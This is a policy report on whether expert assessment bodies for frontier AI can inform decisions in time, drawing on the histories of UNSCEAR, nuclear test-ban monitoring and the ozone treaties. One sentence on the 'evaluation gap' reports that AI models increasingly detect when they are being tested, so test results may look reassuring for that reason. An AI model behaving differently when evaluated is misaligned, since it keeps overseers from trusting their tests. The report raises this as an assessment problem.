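# Scientific assessment bodies for frontier AI risk, and whether they can inform policy in time

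## What an assessment body does, and what it means to be in time

An assessment body is a group with a mandate to review existing evidence on a question and report its judgement to decision-makers. Governments have created such bodies for radiation, the ozone layer, the climate and biodiversity and, since 2023, for artificial intelligence (AI). The members are mostly scientists with other jobs. They review other researchers' findings, judge how reliable they are, and report where experts agree, where they disagree and how confident anyone should be. Ministers, legislators and treaty negotiators then decide how to use the assessment. Whether the most advanced AI needs such bodies, and how early they must exist to be useful, depends partly on the science and partly on when policy decisions have to be made.

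One example of an assessment body is the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the UN General Assembly created in 1955. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes its job as deliberately narrow. Experts from 31 member states evaluate the sources of ionizing radiation, how much of it people receive and how it affects them, then report their findings to the General Assembly. They do not set exposure limits, enforce rules or assess the economic benefits of nuclear technology. Other organisations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, use the committee's findings when they write safety standards.

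### Reviewing, testing, setting standards, regulating

The UNSCEAR experts synthesise evidence, which means they collect and weigh research already done. This is easy to confuse with testing, standard-setting and regulation, particularly in AI, where the same people often move between these activities. Testing produces new evidence, for example by giving an AI model a set of hacking tasks and recording how many it completes. A committee sets a standard when it specifies which tests a developer ought to run, and a regulator can compel the developer to run them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible international functions in AI into eight, and separates "build consensus on opportunities and risks" from safety research, standard-setting and monitoring compliance. It matches the consensus function with a body modelled on the Intergovernmental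 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and assigns the other three to different organisations.

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form useful for decisions, and it allows for assessments that include new research. This report uses the term only for reviews of existing knowledge, but keeps two parts of the definition. The effort must be formal, so that an outsider can tell who took part and who issued the result, and it must be public, which rules out a scientist's private advice to a minister.

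Velasco and colleagues argue that keeping review separate from rule-making protects experts from political pressure and so makes their findings easier to believe. This is plausible but unproven, because their evidence is a comparison of a few UN bodies that also differ in many other ways. The drawback of the separation is clearer, since a body without powers depends on others to act, and they work to a different timetable.

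### Why frontier AI is hard to assess

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write code, summarise a legal file, generate images and operate a computer, unlike a narrow system, which does one job, such as reading mammograms. The systems that count as frontier change quickly. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. An expert group that spends a year on its report therefore risks describing systems that are no longer at the frontier.

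The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate holds, the tasks will become three to eight times as long during a year of drafting. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Radiation scientists never faced a similar problem, because the biological effect of a given dose does not change while a report is being written.

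Companies also hold much of the best evidence. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, by the United Nations panel's figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety, lists information that developers have and outsiders often lack: which data went into training, what safety problems came up along the way, and how the model did on internal tests. Leading companies also run more capable systems in-house than they offer the public. Independent scientists can hardly replicate the results, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

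Traditional assessments rest on peer-reviewed papers and on data from member states. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which grew out of an expert workshop, points out that this works badly for advanced AI, because researchers often release important results outside peer review to have an effect sooner. Assessors who insist on peer review miss the newest findings, but if they relax the rule, they have to vet each paper themselves, including those by employees of the companies under discussion.

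Even public, recent evidence can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict what it will do in use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a result may be reassuring partly because the model detected that it was being tested.

With hard work and good judgement, reviewers can deal with papers that no journal has vetted, but not with data that a company keeps to itself or experiments that nobody has run. Two proposals address these gaps, but both take time. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, which would collect company data and remove the confidential parts before passing it on. Ho and colleagues would have an assessment body publish research agendas and hold conferences to draw scientists towards the gaps.

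### Windows and dilemmas

The length of an assessment matters more because governments don't follow the orderly process that textbooks once described, in which officials notice a problem, ask the scientists, wait for the answer and choose the best option. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy in the late 1970s and found a much messier process. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run largely independently of one another. The first consists of problems, which are conditions that people have come to think somebody should fix, often after an accident or an alarming statistic. The second consists of solutions, which specialists develop for years while looking for a problem to attach them to. The third is politics, meaning elections, public mood,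 pressure from organised interests and changes of personnel.

When the three meet, a policy window opens, a limited period in which a decision on an issue is politically possible. Some windows open on schedule, as when a budget is set or a law comes up for renewal, and others follow a disaster. They close when attention moves on, when a sympathetic minister leaves office, or when the government has done something and considers the matter settled. While a window is open, decision-makers use the evidence they have. A report that would have changed their minds but comes out eight months too late can only inform the next attempt, if there is one.

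Kingdon's account concerns politics and would hold even for a technology that never changed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added a difficulty that comes from the technology itself, now called the Collingridge dilemma. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that a technology is easy to steer in its early days, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say where it should go. By the time the effects are plain, factories, habits and livelihoods depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. One of the book's examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commission was a kind of assessment body, but it did its work before there was evidence to assess.

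Collingridge advised worrying less about prediction and more about keeping decisions easy to reverse. That is sensible where possible, but some decisions about AI can't be reversed. As Bengio and colleagues note, a developer who publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall them.

The recent AI reports describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks a bad rule and waiting for firm evidence risks acting too late. Bengio and colleagues trace it to the two obstacles above, information that companies hold and gaps in the science. As an example of how an early rule can go wrong, they cite some governance schemes that decide which models need oversight by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since found that they can improve a model's performance by spending more computing power when people use it, which a training threshold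 does not count. Such a rule may measure the wrong thing within a couple of years of adoption.

In the United Nations panel's version of the dilemma, the danger is almost entirely that evidence will come too late. Its members write that policymakers cannot decide well without evidence, yet evidence lags so far behind the technology that the chance to decide may have passed by the time it arrives. Bengio and colleagues also count the harm that a premature rule can do. This difference matters for the design of an assessment body. A quick, rough report is better than a slow, careful one if lateness is the main danger. But if bad early rules are just as dangerous, a rough report could itself do harm by lending scientific authority to a rule that the evidence does not yet support.

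Both versions also assume that there is a point after which it is too late. The UN panel judged in July 2026 that the window for shared evidence standards and coordinated oversight was still open. *AI explained*, a public summary from UN News, warns that it may not stay open. Understandably, neither document gives a closing date, though a planner would want that date most.

### The timing condition

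The pieces so far fit into a simple piece of arithmetic. A body informs a decision only if

**start date + set-up time + drafting time + uptake time < date on which the policy window closes.**

The start date is the day of the first formal agreement to create the body. Set-up time runs from that agreement until the members start work, and includes negotiating the mandate, finding money, choosing members and hiring staff. Drafting time runs from the start of work until the report is published. Uptake time runs from publication to a decision that uses the report.

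Suppose that governments agree in January 2030 to create a panel on a new pesticide. A treaty conference at the end of June 2032 will decide whether to ban it. After that, manufacturers will build their plants and the question will not be reopened for a generation. Setting up the panel takes ten months, drafting takes fourteen, and ministries then need a year to turn the findings into negotiating positions. That makes 36 months, so the panel's work is ready for use in January 2033, half a year after the vote, even though nobody was especially slow. To meet the conference date on that schedule, governments would have had to agree on the panel before the end of June 2029. Alternatively, the panel could have issued an interim report after six months of drafting, which would have cut the total to 28 months and made the findings usable in May 2032. Governments could also have given the question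 to an existing committee, which would have needed no set-up time and made the full report usable by March 2032.

The arithmetic simplifies reality in a few respects. It is seldom clear in advance when a window will close, and a closed window may open again, so a late report is not always wasted. A striking report can also help to open a window by turning a condition that people tolerated into a problem they want solved. The terms also affect one another. For example, government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers, the short version of an assessment, line by line. Pouget and colleagues put the whole IPCC process at five to seven years and link the delegates' involvement to how easily governments then take up the findings, so approval may shorten the uptake even though it lengthens the drafting. Clark and colleagues go further and argue that influence comes from the whole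 process of an assessment, of which the report is only the most visible part. If they are right, uptake can begin before there is anything to read. The condition is still useful because it requires anyone who proposes a new body to explain how the time will be spent.

*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay by Hadrien Pouget, joint lead author of the 2024 workshop paper, calls time the biggest challenge. The essay, published on the OECD's AI policy site in autumn 2024, notes that the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI in as little as three years.

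The comparison is strong but needs qualifying. The essay's account of the IPCC runs from a scientific meeting at Villach, Austria, in 1980 to the panel's creation in 1988, so most of that "decade" passed before governments had agreed to create anything. The delay was largely due to a late start date, which a faster secretariat or a shorter report would not have fixed. The other half of the comparison is weaker. The three-year figure is at the short end of the range, and the same essay notes that experts' estimates for particular AI milestones can differ by decades or even centuries. The arrival of human-level AI would also close the policy window only if decisions about such systems become hard to change once the systems exist. That seems right for published weights but is less obvious for a licensing law, which a parliament can amend.

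Meeting the condition only gets a report considered. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, distinguish three judgements that users then make about it. Salience is how far the assessment answers a question its users face at that moment. Credibility is how far they believe the science is sound. Legitimacy is how far they think the process was fair and took account of them. All three judgements vary between users, so a report that satisfies officials in London may not satisfy those in Nairobi.

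Salience depends partly on timing. Cash and colleagues, citing Kingdon, observe that information can fail because it arrives too early in the life of an issue as well as too late. The timing condition sets only a latest date, but a report that appears before anyone has a decision to make may go unread. Legitimacy also affects timing, since it takes time to include more countries and hear their views. Pouget and colleagues thought no single institution could resolve the conflict between speed and inclusion, so they proposed two: a UN process in which governments take part over a cycle of several years, and a separate group of independent scientists who report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year.

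## Nuclear testing: expert bodies before two test-ban treaties

Governments also faced the conflict between speed and inclusion when they tried to ban nuclear weapons tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left countries free to test underground, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids. In the summer of 1958, a conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War took less than eight weeks to agree on a system for detecting tests. A larger group, which eventually drew experts from more than fifty countries, began work on detection in 1976 and was still refining its system when negotiations for the 1996 treaty opened in 1994. UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, instead studied the harm that radiation does to health.

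### Fallout and the radiation committee

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its fallout, or radioactive debris, sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan. India called for a halt to testing, and many doctors and biologists warned of genetic damage around the world. The US Atomic Energy Commission answered with its own report on fallout in February 1955 (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Because the commission also ran the bomb programme, critics called the report a biased justification of testing.

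Scientists outside government wanted a more neutral body to assess the dangers of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Proposes Study* (1955) proposed a UN commission to collect data on contamination from bomb tests, weigh expert opinion on the biological effects and set an agreed danger threshold. In June 1955 the US government announced its own proposal for the UN to pool the world's knowledge of radiation and health. That same month President Eisenhower approved an interagency group's conclusion that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was against American interests unless it was part of a wider disarmament agreement.

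Soraya Boudia has argued that UNSCEAR served to delay the test ban that activists wanted. Linda Richards (2022), in *1945–1964 WHO's Right to Health?*, describes a struggle inside the UN. A World Health Organization (WHO) report of January 1954 had proposed legally binding rules to protect whole populations from radiation. Merril Eisenbud, who directed the Atomic Energy Commission's health and safety laboratory, later helped to initiate UNSCEAR. In Richards's view, UNSCEAR and other supposedly independent groups outmanoeuvred the WHO and blocked Japanese hopes for unbiased research. She cites Eisenbud's own memoir for this, which may overstate his role.

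The minutes of the founding debate, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955), give the suspicion some support. Sir Pierson Dixon, for Britain, thought questions about the use of nuclear weapons "quite out of place". He also opposed an Indian amendment asking the members to evaluate the evidence collectively, because even geneticists within a single country found it hard to agree. The Soviet delegate wanted the Assembly to take a position on the public demand for an end to test explosions, but the Assembly did not do so.

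The wish to deflect calls for a ban explains why the United States and Britain were content with a committee. It explains less well why the vote on 7 November 1955 was unanimous, as Hansard (1955), the British parliamentary record, reports. India and the Soviet Union wanted a ban but also voted for the committee, presumably because they expected its findings to help their case. If so, at least one side was wrong about the effect a scientific report would have.

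The General Assembly created UNSCEAR that December, and it first met in March 1956. The sponsors had wanted eleven member countries, but the number rose to fifteen after Latin American delegations pressed for a wider geographical spread. The scientists handed in their report on 13 June 1958, and the Secretary-General distributed it on 10 August.

According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, a dispatch from the day of publication, the members concluded that even the smallest doses were liable to cause genetic harm. They could not estimate the effects of low doses with any precision, and warned that they might have overestimated or underestimated the danger. The committee rejected a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate end to tests by ten votes to three. It split five to five, with five abstentions, on an Indian proposal to name tests as the main current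 source of rising contamination; the United States voted for it and Britain against. In the final text, the members wrote that all steps to reduce exposure would "act to the benefit of human health", and included an end to contamination by nuclear explosions among those steps. They added that the decision itself lay outside their work.

American diplomats had worried about that sentence for months. In the US State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, sent in May 1958, Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge predicted that readers would take it as a call to stop testing on medical grounds. He reported that, on the draft's most pessimistic assumptions, continued testing would cause between 2,000 and 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year. He conceded that few of the facts were new and that many came from the US National Academy of Sciences, but he expected UN publication to give them worldwide attention.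 On Lodge's account, UNSCEAR contributed legitimacy more than knowledge. If the government was moving towards a suspension of tests, he thought it vital to announce the change before the report came out. The telegram also shows that the State Department had followed the drafting closely and accepted a Belgian version of the conclusion as the best it could get, so the scientists were hardly working in isolation from their governments.

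Lodge had already urged Washington, in the US State Department's *Telegram 1259 From USUN*, to stop belittling fallout and to back the committee's findings. In advice reproduced in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation between John Foster Dulles and Strauss*, the Atomic Energy Commission's own advisers also warned that the country was "approaching a crisis" over testing. They recommended moving most tests underground, which is close to what the 1963 treaty eventually required, and thought this would disadvantage the United States so little that it might do so for a time even if the Soviet Union did not.

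Officials were therefore thinking about UNSCEAR before anyone outside government could read its report, which fits Clark and colleagues' view that influence comes from the whole process. It is harder to establish how much UNSCEAR influenced them. Eisenhower had proposed technical talks with the Soviet Union in April, before either telegram, and the advisers wrote about public unease in general. On 22 August he announced negotiations and a one-year suspension of tests, twelve days after UNSCEAR's report came out but only one day after the Geneva conference on detection ended.

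The treaty came five years later. The IAEA's *UNSCEAR*, an article for the committee's fiftieth anniversary, credits the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty. It may overstate their influence, since it was written for an anniversary and the IAEA relies on the committee's work. Richards and Zavales give several other reasons for the treaty. The enormous test series of 1961 and 1962 raised radioactivity worldwide and made scientists worry about iodine-131 in milk. American war plans came to rely less on very large warheads, which reduced the need for atmospheric tests, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments into moderating their positions.

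Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for progress on radiation risks. That seems too strong for this treaty. India had asked for a halt to testing before UNSCEAR existed, and countries could agree to ban atmospheric tests if they believed fallout did enough harm to be worth ending, even without an agreed estimate of the dose. UNSCEAR did contribute to the treaty by making the word "negligible" hard for any government to defend. But it strengthened a demand that the public was already making, and the treaty might well have come without it.

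### Eight weeks in Geneva

Agreement that fallout was harmful did not settle how each side would know that the other had stopped testing. The United States wanted a control system before it signed a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first because it suspected that foreign inspectors would spy. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the Soviet delegation accepted a British suggestion that technical groups study the problem. In April 1958, Eisenhower proposed a meeting, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted on 9 May. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July and finished on 21 August. Treaty negotiations began on 31 October, less than six months after Khrushchev accepted.

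It helped that Eisenhower had ambiguously described technical studies as "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. Richards and Zavales explain that the Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the American government took it to mean that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation therefore included a very senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

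The experts agreed quickly that existing methods could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans from sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground test releases no debris and can be detected only by its seismic waves, which thousands of earthquakes also produce every year. In 1958 the experts accepted only one way to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the first wave should push the ground up at some stations and pull it down at others. A monitoring network therefore needed enough stations around each event to detect the downward movement, and it needed more of them to identify smaller explosions.

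The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts, but the Soviet side rejected that number. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismic instruments, which he believed would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan but never settled whether a country could veto an inspection on its own soil.

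All these calculations relied on a single test for their data on underground nuclear explosions, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot that the United States had fired in Nevada in September 1957. A new Nevada series produced more data in October 1958, and on 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system would identify explosions reliably only from about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, then testified to Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, where the conference had estimated 20 to 100. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, theorized that a country could weaken a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300 by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

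The Soviet side refused to consider the new data, on the grounds that the instruments differed from those the conference had specified. Late in 1959 a joint working group tried to resolve the dispute but could not agree on a statement, so each delegation attached its own views to the record. The original conference had ended, and no joint body had been checking new results as they came in. Instead, one government presented them in the middle of a negotiation, and the Soviet side treated them as a negotiating tactic.

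The American figures were also uncertain, because only two of the eight underground shots had produced seismic data good enough to judge the system by. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, seismologists knew the true number was approximately zero.

One of the errors is easy to follow. Seismologists measure the size of an event by its magnitude, *m*, on a logarithmic scale. In 1960 American experts related magnitude to the yield of an explosion in kilotons, *Y*, by the formula

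*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*.

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. By this formula, the limit is about 19 kilotons (log *Y* = 1.275), more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. But the relation between magnitude and yield depends on the rock. For the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, later research gave *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*. Magnitude 4.75 there corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons, so the proposed limit would have been almost eight times stricter for Soviet tests than Washington believed. The Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit in March 1960, on condition that smaller tests also stop temporarily, but the talks stalled over inspections.

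In the early 1960s, seismologists found a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. Explosions produce far weaker waves along the Earth's surface, relative to the waves that travel through its interior. The method came too late for the negotiators. By January 1963, Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. In July they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground testing and made no provision for verification. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

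The conference made negotiations possible within ten weeks, and the three nuclear powers then stopped testing for almost three years. The 1963 treaty also banned tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, the two places where the experts had found detection easy. But the experts' authority on underground tests lasted less than five months.

Better seismology might not have led to a comprehensive ban. Richards and Zavales think that the perceived weakness of monitoring "helped strongly" to prevent one, but they also describe opponents who had other reasons. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where, according to the IAEA, 34 members were urging a partial treaty by May 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported even the partial treaty only if a large underground testing programme continued. The Soviet fear of espionage was unrelated to earthquake counts. The faulty estimates gave opponents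 of a full ban a respectable argument, but most of them would have opposed it anyway.

### A group that waited for its window

By the late 1960s, monitoring met the standard the United States had demanded in 1963. Much of the improvement came from an American research programme that followed the Geneva dispute and paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations. The negotiations did not revive, so there was no decision for the improved evidence to inform.

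In July 1973 Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at the Swedish defence research establishment, attended an expert meeting at the Geneva disarmament conference, the standing forum where governments negotiated arms control. Rodolfo Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that they left convinced that one-off meetings would not produce concrete results. They wanted a continuing group with a clear political mandate and a consistent agenda. Sweden submitted working papers in March 1976, other delegations supported the idea, and on 22 July, as Console records, the conference established the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, usually called the GSE.

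The group's task was to work out how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. It reported to the disarmament conference, adopted everything by consensus and had no say in whether governments should ban tests. Unlike members of a strict assessment body, its members also produced new evidence. They ran three global technical trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, in which participating countries collected and exchanged seismic data as they would under a treaty. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes the aim of the last trial as an "operationally realistic" test of a monitoring system. Such a trial could expose practical faults, like poorly calibrated stations, that had contributed to the disputes of 1959.

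Governments discussed a comprehensive ban again in the late 1970s without success. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Cessation of Nuclear-Weapon tests* (1980) observed that they had failed to agree for more than a quarter of a century. Multilateral negotiations opened in January 1994, after the Cold War, and in March the GSE gave the negotiators a report on international seismic monitoring and its plans for the third trial. One design from that year used about 20 arrays (clusters of instruments) and 30 single stations. Richards and Zavales expected this network to detect smaller events than the 1958 experts had hoped to detect with more than three times as many posts.

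The negotiators finished their treaty in September 1996. It extended the ban to underground tests, whose monitoring the National Science Foundation (1996) called the most controversial part of verification. The GSE's procedures became the basis of the treaty's International Monitoring System, which uses four kinds of stations to detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans, sound in the air, and radioactivity in the air. During the talks, the seismic part was the most developed, largely because the GSE had been working on it for so long.

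This comparison within one treaty is the best evidence that the group made a difference. The end of the Cold War would probably have brought negotiations without the GSE, which had to report to governments by consensus and could hardly have forced them. But the group changed the content of the treaty, and perhaps shortened the talks, because the delegates started with a design that experts from rival countries had already agreed on and tried out. The treaty has still not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it, a problem that seismologists could not have solved with more preparation.

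To last two decades, the GSE needed a host that would exist whether or not a treaty was in prospect, and governments willing to pay scientists for work with no deadline. The disarmament conference was that host, and it renewed the group's mandate in 1979. *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993), published by Norway's seismic research institute, NORSAR, opens with a foreword stressing that the country had consistently supported the group. The group's leaders also stayed, with Frode Ringdal of NORSAR serving as scientific secretary for its whole existence. Dahlman signed its unanimous third report to the Conference on Disarmament as chairman in 1984, and was still chairman at the 45th session in August 1996, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996).

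The trials probably mattered as much as the loyalty. Because of them, the GSE always had a network to plan, run or evaluate, whereas a committee that only restated the evidence each year would have had little reason to meet. The GSE's question also stayed the same, so each trial could build on the last. A standing group on frontier AI would not have a fixed question, and it could keep mostly its procedures, its access to data and its members' working relationships ready for a policy window.

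## Ozone: assessments built into the treaty

When governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they also set dates for reviewing their decision and promised to convene expert panels before each review. The seismologists in Geneva, by contrast, had to wait for governments to take up a full test ban again. At the first ozone review, in 1990, governments replaced a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals with a complete phase-out.

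### A decade of rival estimates

Those chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers put them in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning solvents because they are stable, non-toxic and do not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

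Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans within a few years. Further controls then stalled despite more assessments. According to Pielke's *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at up to 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1983. The estimates fell because laboratories remeasured the chemical reactions and modellers updated their models. People who wanted to slow regulation cited the falling numbers. A 1979 British government report reviewed much the same research as the Academy but put more weight on the uncertainties,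 which suited a government that opposed further cuts.

Assessments of the alternatives to CFCs did no better. In 1979 the RAND Corporation estimated that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by no more than 25% at any price, and an Academy committee put the limit at 50%, according to Edward Parson's essay *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Experts disagreed widely at the time, but supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry.

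*Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Parson's history of the ozone treaties, attributes the failure of the early scientific assessments more to a lack of authority than to a lack of knowledge. Several bodies reviewed the same research, and most of them worked for a single government. Small differences in their estimates, or just in their tone, let each side choose the report it liked.

### One assessment instead of several

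In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and data exchange but set no limits on CFCs. They agreed to keep negotiating towards a protocol that would. Two alarming claims followed that year. British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s, and satellite data seemed to show large losses worldwide. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (Parson 2003), a chapter of the same book, recounts that researchers did not begin to resolve either claim until the year after the Protocol. The diplomats in Montreal therefore knew there was a hole but not what had caused it.

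They relied mainly on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume assessment that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and NASA had organised with several other agencies. It drew on about 150 scientists from several countries and came out early in 1986, before negotiations on the protocol opened that December. In Parson's view, it succeeded because it included so many of the leading researchers that nobody could assemble a credible rival. The science had changed rather little, but a government that disliked the conclusions could no longer cite a different report by equally eminent scientists.

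The assessment also contained a finding that negotiators could use. Models predicted fairly small ozone losses if CFC emissions stayed constant and much larger ones if they kept growing. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) later described the Protocol's scientific basis as this prediction that a few more decades of emissions growth would eventually cause substantial depletion.

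The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, doubts that unified science drove the agreement. He emphasises that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production and that cheap substitutes were becoming available. American producers had also complained since the spray-can ban that their European competitors had an unfair advantage, which international limits would remove. They began to reconsider their opposition to limits in 1986, while European producers kept resisting and citing uncertainty. Grundmann adds that perhaps the most important report on long-term depletion, by the international Ozone Trends Panel, came out only in 1988, and that it established that ozone was declining without a consensus on the causes.

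The industry's structure helps explain why a strong treaty was affordable, but it explains the timing less well. CFC production had always been concentrated, and American companies had lived with the spray-can ban for most of a decade. In September 1986, some months after the WMO/NASA assessment, their main lobby group accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production capacity. The assessment had identified growth as the danger. This suggests that the assessment influenced the group's decision but doesn't prove it, since the companies also feared that American regulators would act alone. Grundmann's point about the Trends Panel doesn't count against Parson, whose claim concerns the earlier assessment.

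Other accounts credit American diplomacy. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told a Senate committee that few gamblers would have bet on success when the talks began, though he also credited scientists with a critical role (Benedick, 2005). In *Contrasting Approaches* (1999), he objected to "revisionists" who called Montreal an easy victory. He had an interest in presenting the talks as difficult, but the American position was indeed unsettled until late. On 12 May 1987, four months before the signing, a White House official reported that government agencies still held "somewhat differing positions" on parts of the protocol (Bledsoe (1987), in *Stratospheric Ozone Status*). American pressure therefore also needs explaining. The assessment probably helped supporters of controls win the argument inside the government, although it is hard to establish how much.

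Parson's argument is most convincing as an explanation of when controls were adopted. Substitutes and the small number of producers made controls affordable, and the assessment removed the most defensible reason for delaying them.

### How Article 6 works

The 1987 treaty froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The second cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Carvalho (1998) writes in *Technology Assessment for the Montreal Protocol* that the drafters suspected these limits might be too weak to protect the ozone layer and easier to meet than industry admitted.

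They therefore included a procedure for changing the limits. Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) covers the reviews, and a paragraph of Article 2 covers the decisions that follow:

1. At least a year before each review, the parties convene panels of experts and decide who will sit on them and what they will study.
2. Within a year, the panels report on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics.
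3. The parties review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that.
4. The secretariat circulates any proposal to change the limits at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
5. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority, subject to further conditions on which countries make it up.
6. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies governments.

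The last step saves the most time. Governments need an amendment to add a new chemical to the treaty, and the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They can tighten the limits on a chemical already listed through an "adjustment", which requires no ratification. Ratification can delay an agreement for decades. The 1996 test-ban treaty is still not in force because a few governments have not ratified it.

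Article 6 guarantees that the parties will meet with the power to act and with recent evidence to consider. The panels make no decisions, and the parties are free to leave the limits unchanged.

### The London tightening

The parties started the assessments early. The Ozone Trends Panel's findings in March 1988 increased the pressure for stronger controls, and that year the chemical company DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Multinational Monitor (1990) dismissed the promise as mostly public relations, because DuPont set no timetable and would stop only when alternatives were available. On 17 and 18 October 1988, more than two months before the Protocol came into force, a working group in The Hague set up four panels. Several hundred experts contributed, and UNEP had a draft synthesis of their reports nine months later, by 25 July 1989.

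The panels found that the 1987 limits were far too weak. Even if every country complied, chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from about 3 parts per billion to about 8 by 2050. The Antarctic hole had first appeared at 1.5 to 2 parts per billion. Evidence now strongly indicated that chemicals containing chlorine and bromine were mainly responsible for the hole. The models behind the Protocol had left out the reactions on polar clouds that caused the hole.

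UNEP set out five options, each with its likely effects, feasibility and cost. Phasing out CFCs alone would still leave about 6 parts per billion of chlorine in 2050, partly because use of the solvent methyl chloroform was growing. If governments also phased out methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, the level would fall to 3.5. To get slightly below the 1989 level, they would also have to restrict some of the CFC substitutes that contained chlorine. These options were more useful to negotiators than a single recommendation, because they showed how much each concession would harm the ozone layer.

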